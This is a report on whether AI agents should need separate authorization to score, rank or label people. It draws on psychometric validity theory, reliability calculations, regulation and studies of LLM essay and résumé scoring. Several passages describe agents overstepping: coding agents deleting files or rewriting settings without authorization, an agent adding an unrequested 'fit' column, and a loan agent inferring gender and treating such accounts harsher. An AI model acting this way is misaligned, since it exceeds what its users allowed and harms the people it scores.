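# Should AI agents need separate authorization to produce scores that others act on?

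## What a score is and what authorizing one could mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and data, with limited human direction. Companies, hospitals and government offices give agents permission to read files and write reports. An agent with those permissions can also rate, rank or label the people in the files, and somebody else may then use the result to decide whom to hire, dismiss, treat or lend to. The question is whether producing such a rating should require separate permission, tied to evidence that the rating means what its readers think it means. This question involves psychological testing, computer security, data protection and employment law.

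Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for one job, and someone in the personnel department asks an agent to summarize them. The agent can open the folder of applications and write a report. Its report has a paragraph on each applicant and a column that nobody requested, headed "fit", with a number from 0 to 100 beside each name. A recruiter sorts the report by that column and interviews only the people at the top. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) uses the term "top-down selection" for choosing applicants in order of test score, from the highest down. The recruiter does this with the fit numbers, although the applicants never took a test.

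The agent had permission to read, summarize and write, but it also measured people. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that lawful access to data does not by itself justify the claims someone draws from it, and they also use hiring as an example. Suppose a system accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. An employer reads an applicant's low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The accuracy of the forecast does not show that anyone has measured diligence, or that rejection is the right response. The fit rating has less support than this forecast, because nobody has said what "fit" is supposed to predict.

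Many organizations screen résumés with general-purpose language models that they have not adapted to the task, according to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026). There is also good evidence, though from programming, that agents do things nobody asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether four coding agents, given harmless jobs such as tidying a folder, went beyond what the user had authorized. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the one product that stops to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model, while the three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. One of those three, Claude Code, never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to, but did so in 17.1% of runs on the same scenarios without that statement.

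These were deleted files and rewritten settings, so the percentages don't measure how often agents add ratings. Qu and colleagues' definition is more useful here. They call an action overeager only if the prompt doesn't authorize it, explicitly or implicitly. Whether the prompt authorizes the fit column depends on how specifically one describes the permitted actions. The column is permitted if the description is "write the report", but arguably not if it is "write a summary of each application". Much of the disagreement over separate authorization is about whether anyone should have to describe permissions that specifically.

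### How a score differs from a summary

A score is a number, rank, grade or label assigned to a person or case to represent a quality or likelihood. NCME restricts the word to numbers, and its examples include course grades and ratings. The wider definition suits this report better because people can act on a "high risk" label just as they can on an 87.

In *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains how a score differs from a description by comparing the two evaluations a professor gives each student essay. The first is several paragraphs of comments. The professor can fit these to the student, writing about prose style for a would-be journalist and practical applications for a nursing student, and can rely on months of shared conversation in class. The second is a letter grade. Deans, law schools and employers who have never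 met the student can read the grade, and a computer can average it with others, because it leaves out everything that depended on context. The grading database at Nguyen's university has a box for notes, but notes can't be averaged, and little trace of them remains by the time senior administrators see the figures.

The fit column has the same properties. It puts people on one scale even when their summaries give no common measure for comparing them. For example, someone who retrained after twenty years in logistics and a new graduate with one good internship are now four points apart. Anyone can copy the column into another system without the summaries. The column also makes reading the summaries optional. Reading 1,000 of them at a minute each takes nearly seventeen hours, while sorting the column takes a second.

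The line between the two is less clear than the example suggests, because a tool can score things without showing a score. In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan consider a tool that helps US government agencies find the relevant public comments on a proposed regulation. The tool doesn't decide anyone's case and may not display any numbers, but it has to rank the comments by some definition of relevance, and officials then give their attention according to that ranking. By this reasoning, the agent in the example would still have scored the applicants if it had dropped the column and just put the best summaries first.

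Wording can also assign a label. Mukundan and colleagues describe a clinical summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". The text is still fluent, but the patient now has a label. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical loan-servicing agent whose lender keeps no record of customers' gender. While drafting a reminder in a suitable tone, the agent infers from a name that the customer is probably a woman. It then proposes collection or a freeze more often for such accounts than for others with the same repayment risk. The label never appears in the report, so an auditor would have to look for it in the agent's record of its own reasoning.

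The workable boundary probably lies near the properties in the fit column. An output would count as a score if it placed cases on a common scale, or in common categories, so that someone could treat them differently without looking further. A rule that covered only visible numbers would miss many scores, while covering every evaluative word would include most writing about people.

### Makers, users, subjects and instruments

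Every score involves a score maker, who produces it, a score user, who acts on it, and a score subject, whom it describes. In established testing, the first two roles come with duties. NCME defines a test developer as whoever is responsible for designing a test and documenting its technical quality for an intended purpose. A test user is whoever chooses the test, interprets the results and makes decisions based even partly on them. The recruiter plainly fits the part of this definition about interpreting results and making decisions, but did not choose the test. The score maker is harder to identify. The agent produced the rating, but a program cannot be held responsible for it, and the employer that deployed the agent and the company that trained the underlying model can each say the other is responsible.

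The question of who is responsible for a score has already reached the courts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminated against them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes a November filing in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

The person being scored usually has no part in the exchange. Interviews and ratings in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) suggest that people mind this more when the inference goes to a third party. Participants were moderately comfortable with an AI company holding its own system's inferences about them (an average of 3.75 on a five-point scale), and the gap between that company and third parties was the largest effect in the ratings. Each question paired a recipient with a typical use, such as advertisers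 with targeting, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of the recipient from that of the use. A job applicant whose rating passes from an agent to a recruiter has reason to care about both who receives it and how it is used.

An instrument is a fixed procedure for producing scores, such as an examination, a rating scale or a risk tool. NCME's definition of a test requires a systematic sample of behavior in a specified domain and a "standardized process" for scoring it. Workday's products at least look like instruments. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches an opening, and a third finds past applicants who might suit a new one. Each product has a name, and each customer switches it on and configures it, so an outsider can ask what it is for and test it.

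An agent can produce a score without an instrument behind it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the recipient of a broad objective may have to break it into sub-tasks. Given a broad request such as "Summarize these applications," an agent may reasonably assume that a reader of 1,000 summaries will want to know where to begin, make ordering them a sub-task, and devise a scale to do it. That scale exists only for that report. For next month's batch, the agent might give stars out of five, or give more weight to degrees and less to experience, without anyone having decided on the change.

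The difference is one of degree. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026), a test of two commercial recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. One of the two, Talenteria, advertises that it uses ChatGPT for initial screening. A product can keep the same name and place on the screen without using a fixed procedure to produce its scores. Still, the investigators could discover this by setting up ten identical job listings and submitting ten identical CVs, whereas nobody could test the fit column until the recruiter already had it.

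### Four meanings of authorization

To a software engineer, authorization is a technical permission. The agent in the example holds a digital credential whose scope, the list of operations and resources it covers, might run: read the applications folder, write to the reports folder. Ratings do not come into it. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a fuller account, in which an agent's authority combines four sets of permissions:

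Authority = data access + inference rights + tool rights + action rights

The plus signs mean that the sets are combined. Ordinary access control deals with the first set. Permission to produce a score would belong to the second, which no standard yet defines. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same gap. It says that giving an agent the least access it needs to each tool does not limit what it can infer by combining them, so a scope would also have to constrain derived outputs. Sometimes inference needs no access to the protected records. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a navigation app in Taiwan that displayed accurate countdowns for red lights. The official signal data was on closed government networks, but the company worked out the timings from where and when vehicles stopped.

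A manager is more likely to take authorization to mean an organization's sign-off. A hiring committee, for example, might review the evidence for using a fit rating in warehouse hiring and approve it for those jobs only. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which a system must pass an impact assessment before deployment and an internal body can stop it. A company that buys a scoring product can sign off when it decides whether to turn the feature on. When an agent adds a column of scores halfway through a task, the organization has no similar point at which to approve them.

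In psychology, authorization often means a professional qualification to use a test. A psychologist who assesses a child's intelligence typically holds a license, whereas the recruiter needed no qualification to sort a column. Publishers also commonly restrict the sale of intelligence tests to buyers with relevant training. The qualification belongs to a person and covers many tests. It rests on the idea that untrained people draw bad conclusions even from sound tests.

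Lawyers will look for something the law requires before anyone may sell or use a scoring system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies systems for screening job applicants as high-risk. Mukundan and colleagues list testing, risk management and attention to what the data are assumed to measure among the duties for high-risk systems. The Act also prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This prohibition applies to the inference itself, regardless of what anyone does with the result.

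A score can have one of these authorizations and lack the rest. The fit rating had technical clearance, in that no software control blocked it, but nobody had considered whether it had any of the other three.

### The main answers

Darapaneni and colleagues ask whether governance should begin when a system creates a piece of information, or when someone stores it, relies on it, passes it on or acts on it. They leave the question open. The main positions on scoring differ largely over which of these events should trigger governance.

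One position is that an AI agent should need a scoring permission for every score others will act on. The permission would cover a given kind of score for a given use, and would be separate from permission to read data or write text. Whoever grants it would first want validation, meaning evidence that the score supports the stated interpretation for that use. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar requirement, the "Validity Case", in which an institution would state each consequential claim about people, give evidence for it, and rely on it only to the extent that the evidence supports it.

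Others would regulate only the use of scores. An agent could rate anything, and duties would begin when somebody relied on a rating to decide how to treat a person. The employer would be responsible for the recruiter's shortlist, but a column of fit scores that nobody consulted would create no duties.

A narrower permission requirement would apply only to high-stakes uses, those with important and direct consequences for the people concerned. An agent would need permission to produce a rating used to decide who gets an interview, but not one that a clerk uses to choose which applications to check first for missing pages.

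The last position relies on disclosure and liability. Makers and users would need no permission in advance, but they would have to tell people about the scores and pay for the harm they cause. *Mobley v. Workday* is an example of liability being tested in court. A federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. In November, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group.

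## How a test is shown to be fit for a use

Requiring evidence before an agent may score people means deciding what counts as evidence. Psychologists have worked on that question since at least the early 1950s. The field's main answer is in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and NCME. The *Standards* defines validity as the extent to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. It calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect, because one test can support some conclusions and not others. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students well in next year's course would not show that a school could judge its teachers by the results.

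The same reasoning applies to more than examinations. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick used "score" for any coding or summary of consistent behavior, including clinical appraisals, ratings and verbal reports written by a computer. In his view, the same principles apply to the fit column.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards* is still the newest. AERA, APA and NCME announced in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) that they had appointed a committee to revise it. In 2026, AERA and NCME were still asking their members to comment on proposed changes to the chapters on scoring, workplace testing and the responsibilities of test users. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that the NCME members who responded wanted the next edition to address AI and automation.

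### Measuring a quality that nobody can observe

Some tests need very little theory. An employer who wants a typist can ask applicants to type. An employer can also use a test that looks nothing like the job, such as arranging blocks, if people who do well on it also do well at the job. A test is harder to justify when its score is supposed to represent a quality such as anxiety, diligence or fit, which nobody can observe directly and which no single outcome is agreed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a construct. They used the term construct validation for the work of defending a test as a measure of it.

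In their example, scores on a test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) This correlation shows only that X predicts sweating. If somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant. X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

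The investigator therefore collects more results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with an anxiety disorder have the highest average score of four groups, and those diagnosed as psychopathic have the lowest. If X measured ambition, one would expect it to correlate with students' social class and career aims, but it has almost no correlation with either. None of these results is conclusive, but together they make anxiety a much better explanation than ambition.

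Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The fit rating has no such network. "Fit" could mean having the skills in the advertisement, sharing the company's values or being likely to stay, and each meaning leads to different predictions. Until the employer chooses one, no result could count against the rating. Cronbach and Meehl complained that some testers filled this gap with elaborate stories, and replied, "Rationalization is not construct validation." The warning applies to agents because a language model can write a fluent justification for every number in the column.

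They also thought that investigators should estimate how valid a test is, rather than declare it valid. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a proposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, squaring gives a tentative minimum of 36% for the share that creativity explains, which would put that share between 36% and 84%. But a permission is either granted or refused, so whoever grants it has to decide how much validity is enough. AERA, APA and NCME accept that the answer may depend on the stakes.

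Messick described two ways a score can miss its construct, the quality it is meant to measure. An assessment can be too narrow and leave out important parts of that quality. A fit rating based on application documents, for example, probably leaves out how somebody behaves toward colleagues. An assessment can also be too broad, so that something irrelevant affects the score. In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge contains difficult prose, so people with limited English get scores that are too low. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the score is claimed to show. Polished writing may be a fair thing to reward in an applicant for a press office but not in an applicant for a warehouse.

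### Five sources of evidence

AERA, APA and NCME list five sources of validity evidence. They don't require all five for every test, but they do want support for each claim that an interpretation depends on.

Evidence from content concerns whether the test covers what it is supposed to measure. For a warehouse job, people who know the work could list its tasks, rate their importance and check whether anything in an application is relevant to them. Evidence from response processes concerns how test takers reach their answers, or how judges reach their ratings. A judge grading the content of an essay, for example, should not be influenced by the handwriting. To test an agent, an investigator could change the layout of a résumé or the applicant's name and see whether the rating changes. This would be better evidence than the agent's own account of its reasons, which might not describe what produced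 the rating.

Internal structure is how the parts of a score relate to each other. If "fit" combines skills, experience and motivation, the three ratings should measure different things, but they might all reflect one general impression of the applicant. There should also be a reason for the weight of each part.

Relations to other variables include correlations like those in the anxiety example, high with other measures of the same quality and low with measures of different qualities. They also include correlations with a criterion, an outcome the score is supposed to predict, such as later job performance. The last source, consequences, is about whether the promised benefits occur and whether a flaw in the score causes any harm.

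In 2023, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the main US association of psychologists who study work, called for AI-based hiring assessments to be backed by the same kinds of evidence as written tests. Under its guidance, scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent on reassessment and be fair to applicants. Developers should also document their decisions well enough for others to audit them.

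### Testing the argument for a fit rating

An employer can't tell from a list of sources which evidence to collect first, or what is missing. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed a method for working this out. The people who propose a score write out the reasoning that leads from a person's performance to a decision, then evaluate each step. The usual steps are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

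Kane does not count a poorly defined interpretation as valid, so the fit rating fails before the first step. Suppose the employer defines the rating as an estimate of how well an applicant would perform a particular warehouse job in the first year. More ambitious claims need more support, and this one is moderately ambitious because it forecasts an outcome but does not describe what sort of person the applicant is.

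Scoring is the step that turns an application into a number. The employer needs a written rule for what earns a high rating, evidence that the rule suits the job, and evidence that the agent follows it without favoring some groups. Trained people could rate a sample of applications by the same rule, and the employer could compare their ratings with the agent's.

Agreement with people is not enough, as the history of automated essay grading shows. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2025) describes a 1966 system that relied on the fourth root of an essay's word count. Good essays are often longer, so this measure can agree with teachers to some extent, but a student could raise the score by padding. Burstein and LaFlair, who work for the language-testing company Duolingo, also describe a 2002 study in which researchers invited people to trick a later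 essay-scoring program. Long, repetitive essays distorted its scores. Applicants could similarly try to trick the agent by copying phrases from the job advertisement. Burstein and LaFlair argue that if the scoring step fails, the whole argument fails, even with good evidence for the later steps.

Generalization is the step from the number an applicant got this time to the number the same applicant would get on average over equivalent occasions. This requires reliability, the extent to which a score stays the same when somebody repeats the measurement and the thing measured has not changed. Researchers usually express it as a figure from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between people and not error. From this they can calculate the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the error in one person's score:

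SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary across people. If the fit ratings have an SD of 15 and a reliability of 0.80, the SEM is 15 × √0.20, or about 6.7 points.

Suppose the career-changer from the earlier example has a rating of 68 and the new graduate has 72. A range of one SEM either side is about 61 to 75 for the first and 65 to 79 for the second. Because both ratings contain error, the standard error of the difference between them is larger, at 6.7 × √2, or about 9.5 points. The observed difference of 4 is less than half of that, so the recruiter can't confidently tell the two applicants apart. To be 95% confident that a gap was more than measurement error, the recruiter would need one of nearly 19 points. For a 4-point gap to be enough, the reliability would have to be about 0.99. If true scores and errors both follow a normal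 distribution, the graduate is the stronger applicant on this scale about 65% of the time, so choosing the graduate is still slightly better than tossing a coin. The sorted column doesn't show how uncertain the order is.

To measure the reliability of the agent's ratings, the employer would have to decide what counts as repeating the measurement. The agent could rate the same applications again with the same instructions. It could also rate them in a different order, after a change of layout, at the request of another recruiter or with next month's version of the model. Each of these can introduce its own error. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly reliable on the first test, but may still change its rating when an applicant switches fonts. Privacy International found that identical CVs got different scores, so even the first test, which is the easiest,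 is worth running.

Extrapolation is the step from the rating to job performance. The employer could have the agent rate new applicants, withhold the ratings from the people who do the hiring, and compare the ratings of those hired with their performance a year later. AERA, APA and NCME call this a predictive study. In a concurrent study, the agent rates current employees and the employer compares the ratings with their present performance. This is faster but provides less evidence about applicants.

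In both designs, nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have worked. The measure of performance may also be poor. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist whose judgment serves as the criterion for a test of rigidity. The psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test may be no worse than the psychiatrist's judgment. In the warehouse, supervisors and the agent might both give higher marks to people who write well, so they would agree for a reason unrelated to the work. Messick accepted that small samples or bad criteria sometimes make such studies impractical. The employer then still has to make a convincing case, using stronger evidence of other kinds.

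In the decision step, the employer uses the forecast to choose whom to interview. An accurate forecast of warehouse performance does not show that interviewing only the highest-ranked applicants is the best way to hire. AERA, APA and NCME give the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. Even if the scores correctly predict who will do well, the policy could be a mistake, because the children with low scores might benefit most from attending. Messick recommended comparing a proposed use with its alternatives, including training people instead of selecting them. The employer would also need a defensible way to choose the cut-off, which raises further problems.

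Validation takes months of work, and much of it requires a procedure that stays the same throughout. An employer who wants validated ratings has to choose an instrument first and have the agent apply it.

### When the use changes

Kane states that validating the interpretation of a score does not validate a use of it, and the question of a scoring permission depends on this rule. Suppose that the employer completes all the work above, and that a year later a manager uses the saved ratings to decide which warehouse staff to dismiss. The evidence concerned applicants' likely performance in their first year, not who should be dismissed once a year of actual performance is on record.

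AERA, APA and NCME make test developers responsible for evidence about the uses they intend. Anyone who proposes a different use is responsible for justifying it, and for collecting new evidence if necessary. Developers should also warn people about likely misuses. These duties assume that a developer has stated an intended use. Nobody did that for the fit column, so even the recruiter's original sorting was a use without a justification. Kane points out, however, that rejecting a use doesn't necessarily discredit the interpretation behind it. The rating might be a good forecast of first-year performance even if it is useless for deciding on dismissals.

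Taken literally, the rule would require a separate study for every employer and every job. Psychologists once came close to believing that such studies were necessary, because the correlation between a test and job performance varied widely between workplaces. Later analyses that pooled many studies found that, in some fields, much of the variation came from small samples and other statistical problems. AERA, APA and NCME therefore let test users rely on earlier studies if there are many of them, they cover similar situations, and their results are consistent. A small local study can even be misleading in those circumstances. So a new warehouse would not always need its own scoring permission.

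Evidence can be borrowed only for an instrument that has already been studied, so an agent that makes up a scale for each report has none to borrow. Even an established instrument can lose some of its support when it is revised, since AERA, APA and NCME want fresh validation of the interpretations drawn from a revised test. It is not obvious what counts as a revision when the instrument is a prompt and a language model. Replacing the model probably should count, and rewording the scoring rule almost certainly should. A permission would need either a list of changes that end it or an expiry date.

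### Who may buy and interpret a test

Some test publishers set detailed limits on who may buy their products. Pearson, which publishes the widely used Wechsler intelligence scales, sorts its products into levels. Anyone may buy those at the lowest level. The middle level generally requires a relevant master's degree with training in assessment, or an equivalent professional certification. The highest level, which includes the Wechsler scales, generally requires either a doctorate with training in assessment or a license to practice. Professional bodies also certify test users. The British Psychological Society, for example, awards qualifications in test use to non-psychologists who give ability and personality tests at work.

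These restrictions exist partly because the way someone gives a test can change the result. Cronbach and Meehl mention that scores can shift when the instructions change from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer". Interpreting scores also takes skill. A low mathematics score means something different if the errors show that the student kept misreading the questions, and a trained user is more likely to check. The restrictions also help keep the questions from circulating freely, which would let people practice them and improve their scores without improving the ability being tested.

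This system depends on a sale, which gives the publisher a chance to ask who is buying. The recruiter in the example bought no test and may not have realized that there was one. A company could require training for anyone who acts on an agent's ratings. This would help, because a trained recruiter would know not to rank people on a four-point difference. But training would not tell the recruiter what "fit" means or supply a missing study, so a requirement for qualified users could not replace a requirement for evidence.

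### Disputes about validity

Psychologists disagree about parts of this account, including the definition of validity. No definition satisfies everyone in the debate, according to Bandalos (2018) in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defend a much simpler definition of validity in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature moves the mercury, whatever anyone then does with the reading. In the hiring example, fit may be just a mixture of education, experience and prose style that an agent has put under one name, rather than an attribute of a person. Such a mixture could predict who does well in a job without measuring anything in Borsboom and colleagues'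 sense.

One objection to the causal definition is that causes are hard to establish, especially in people's minds. Its defenders reply that a theory shouldn't leave out a claim just because it is hard to check. The choice of definition affects what a permission would cover. Under the causal definition, a reviewer could approve an instrument once as a measure of, say, verbal ability, and leave its uses to someone else. The definition of AERA, APA and NCME is broader and would require each approval to name a use. The causal definition is clearer about measurement, but an employer who adopted it would still need to justify rejecting people because of their scores. The broader definition seems more practical for a scoring permission, because what happens to an applicant depends on how the score is used.

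Measurement specialists also disagree about whether the effects of testing belong to validity. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) distinguished the scientific question of whether a test is an adequate measure from the ethical question of whether a proposed use is appropriate. By 1995, Messick treated both as parts of validity. Some specialists object that this makes the concept too broad and confuses what a score means with whether people ought to use it. Messick replied that values had always been part of validity. Calling a quality "competence" or "intelligence" already expresses approval of it, and including such judgments in validation opens them to debate.

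Messick did not think that every bad effect makes a use invalid, and neither do AERA, APA and NCME. Suppose a hiring test passes fewer people from one group than from another. If the gap comes only from differences in skills the job requires, they treat it as a matter of social policy, not validity. If it arises because the test demands sophisticated reading for a job that needs very little, they fault the interpretation of the scores. Either way, somebody has to find out why the gap exists. The disagreement is largely about whose job this is and what to call it, but the label could matter in a permission system, because a reviewer told to check only validity might approve an accurate rating that has unacceptable effects.

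Critics complain that much validation is weak, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to copy the system. *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019), a post on the blog Replication Index, points out that a well-replicated result can still be wrong if the measures behind it lack construct validity, and that nobody has made clear what a measure must do to have it. Borsboom (2006) wrote that a century of progress in the mathematics of measurement had barely reached mainstream psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl had already observed in 1955 that many tests of constructs went unvalidated.

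Opponents of a scoring permission could reasonably say that it would hold agents to a standard that much of psychology has not met. But the Replication Index complaint is mainly about measures that researchers use to test theories, and no one loses a job interview because of a weak questionnaire in a journal article. The more serious difficulty is that psychologists have not agreed on a minimum amount of evidence. A reviewer would have to set one for each use, and a lenient reviewer could approve the kind of plausible story that Cronbach and Meehl warned about.

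## What is known about scores made by language models and agents

Language models score about as well as trained people in some settings and no better than chance in others, and it is hard to predict which. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which a model reads one item, such as an essay or a résumé, and returns one score. Very few studies test agents that gather evidence over several steps before scoring anyone, so most of these results apply to the fit column only by analogy.

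### Marking student work

Researchers usually measure agreement between a model and a human marker with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large differences more than small ones. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025, with QWK ranging from 0.00 to 0.97. The studies most often used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

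Newer models' agreement with human markers still varies a lot. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. They tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model and tested it on the rest. The highest QWK for any model or combination of models was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 agreed with staff better than the other two models at Cambridge and worse than them at Manchester Metropolitan, so a trial at Cambridge alone would have been a poor guide for Manchester Metropolitan.

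All three models marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. Averaging their marks did not fix this, because they all made the same mistake. The models' marks also depended more on linguistic features than the staff's marks did. This may be an example of the problem Messick described, in which something irrelevant affects a score, although good writing is part of what a university teaches.

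Human markers also disagree with each other. In older studies of university marking, correlations between two people marking the same work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's rank correlation with staff at Cambridge, 0.67, is within that range. At the other two universities, the correlations were near the bottom of the range or below it.

Language models can sometimes agree with a human marker more closely than another human does. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, asked GPT-4 to score essays from three tests without giving it any examples. On essays from the TOEFL test of English that two people had rated, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the second person's ratings, compared with 0.70 for the first person's. Over the full sample, though, e-rater,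 an older essay-scoring program built by the testing company ETS, agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three tests. On the GRE, for example, quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.88 for e-rater and 0.76 for GPT-4.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each score the same 996 short answers to science questions three times, on a scale from 0 to 4. For a correct answer and an incorrect answer picked at random, there was about a 91% chance that GPT gave the correct one a higher score. The chance was 76% for a statistical model that used only the length of the answer and its overlap with a reference answer.

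The three models ranked the answers similarly, with correlations of about 0.9 between each pair, but some were stricter than others. With a pass mark of 3, GPT passed 173 of the 250 correct answers and Qianwen passed 125. All three models were wrong about the same 89 answers, so asking a second or third model would not have caught those mistakes. Zhao and Li relied on the labels that came with the data and did not have teachers rate the answers independently.

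### Rating résumés

Résumés are harder to study because nobody knows the correct ranking of a pile of applicants. Researchers can instead write résumés that differ in a known way. Castleman gave nine models pairs in which one applicant had all the relevant qualifications of the other plus one to three more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better applicant in 96% of pairs. When the two differed by a single qualification, its accuracy was 87% or 93%, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-5's was 83% or 90%. On real résumés, the nine models' accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average. Most models' typical error was declining to choose, which does less harm than choosing the worse applicant as long as somebody then reads both résumés.

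The form of the question also affects the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, made 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and ran each of four models 20 times on each résumé. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. Removing three required qualifications from a résumé for a software job lowered one model's average score for it from 72.0 to 59.5. The same model still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time when the only options were to shortlist or reject.

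When comparing two résumés directly, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If an agent compares applicants while reading a folder of 1,000 applications in alphabetical order, an applicant's surname could affect the ranking.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, changed how résumés presented their facts without changing the facts themselves. They padded the text, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose or imitated the errors software makes when extracting text from a document. These changes altered the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two applicants. The models tested were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the rates may well be lower for the models that large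 employers use.

Recent evidence on bias is more reassuring about groups than about individuals. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. *Beyond the Name* (2026) puts any ethnic effect common to the models it tested at less than 0.13 points out of 100. Castleman found larger differences when models had to choose between equally qualified applicants. Most of these differences disadvantaged white men, and GPT-5 showed almost none.

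But an audit that compares only group averages can miss large differences between individual scores. One model in Roy and colleagues' study gave the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. In other cases, the name from the disadvantaged group got the higher score. Roy and colleagues picked these examples afterwards, so the examples show how far apart two scores can be, not how often this happens.

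None of these résumé studies followed applicants into a job, so they do not test the extrapolation step of Kane's argument. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes a field experiment that did follow applicants. It randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Applicants assigned to the AI received 12% more offers than those assigned to a human, and 18% more of them were still in the job after a month. But human recruiters evaluated all the interviews, so this is evidence for AI interviewing, not AI scoring.

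### Scoring the same case twice

Measuring a model's reliability is much cheaper than measuring a human marker's, because nobody has to pay a second person to read everything. The average of Zhao and Li's three runs had a reliability of 0.977 to 0.992. Yet GPT gave an answer exactly the same score in two runs only 36% of the time, and DeepSeek 72%. The typical change was 0.1 to 0.24 points on the four-point scale. Reliability is high because these changes are small compared with the difference between good and bad answers, but they can still move a student across a pass mark.

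Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models gave better answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test without changing anything. Both runs used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 with its temperature, which controls how random the output is, set to zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual verdicts changed. Someone comparing two models can accept this because the changes mostly cancel out, but an applicant who receives only one verdict has no others to offset a change.

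Some model judges are more consistent. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of how well agents follow written instructions for a task, two runs of the model judge disagreed on 3.3% of 941 decisions, and human reviewers disagreed with each run about as often. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made 40 comparisons three times, and two runs picked the same winner 84.2% of the time on average. In *RuleTrek* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules, the correlation between a model judge's scores and human raters' scores was between 0.82 and 0.86, while the correlation between two humans' scores was at least 0.93.

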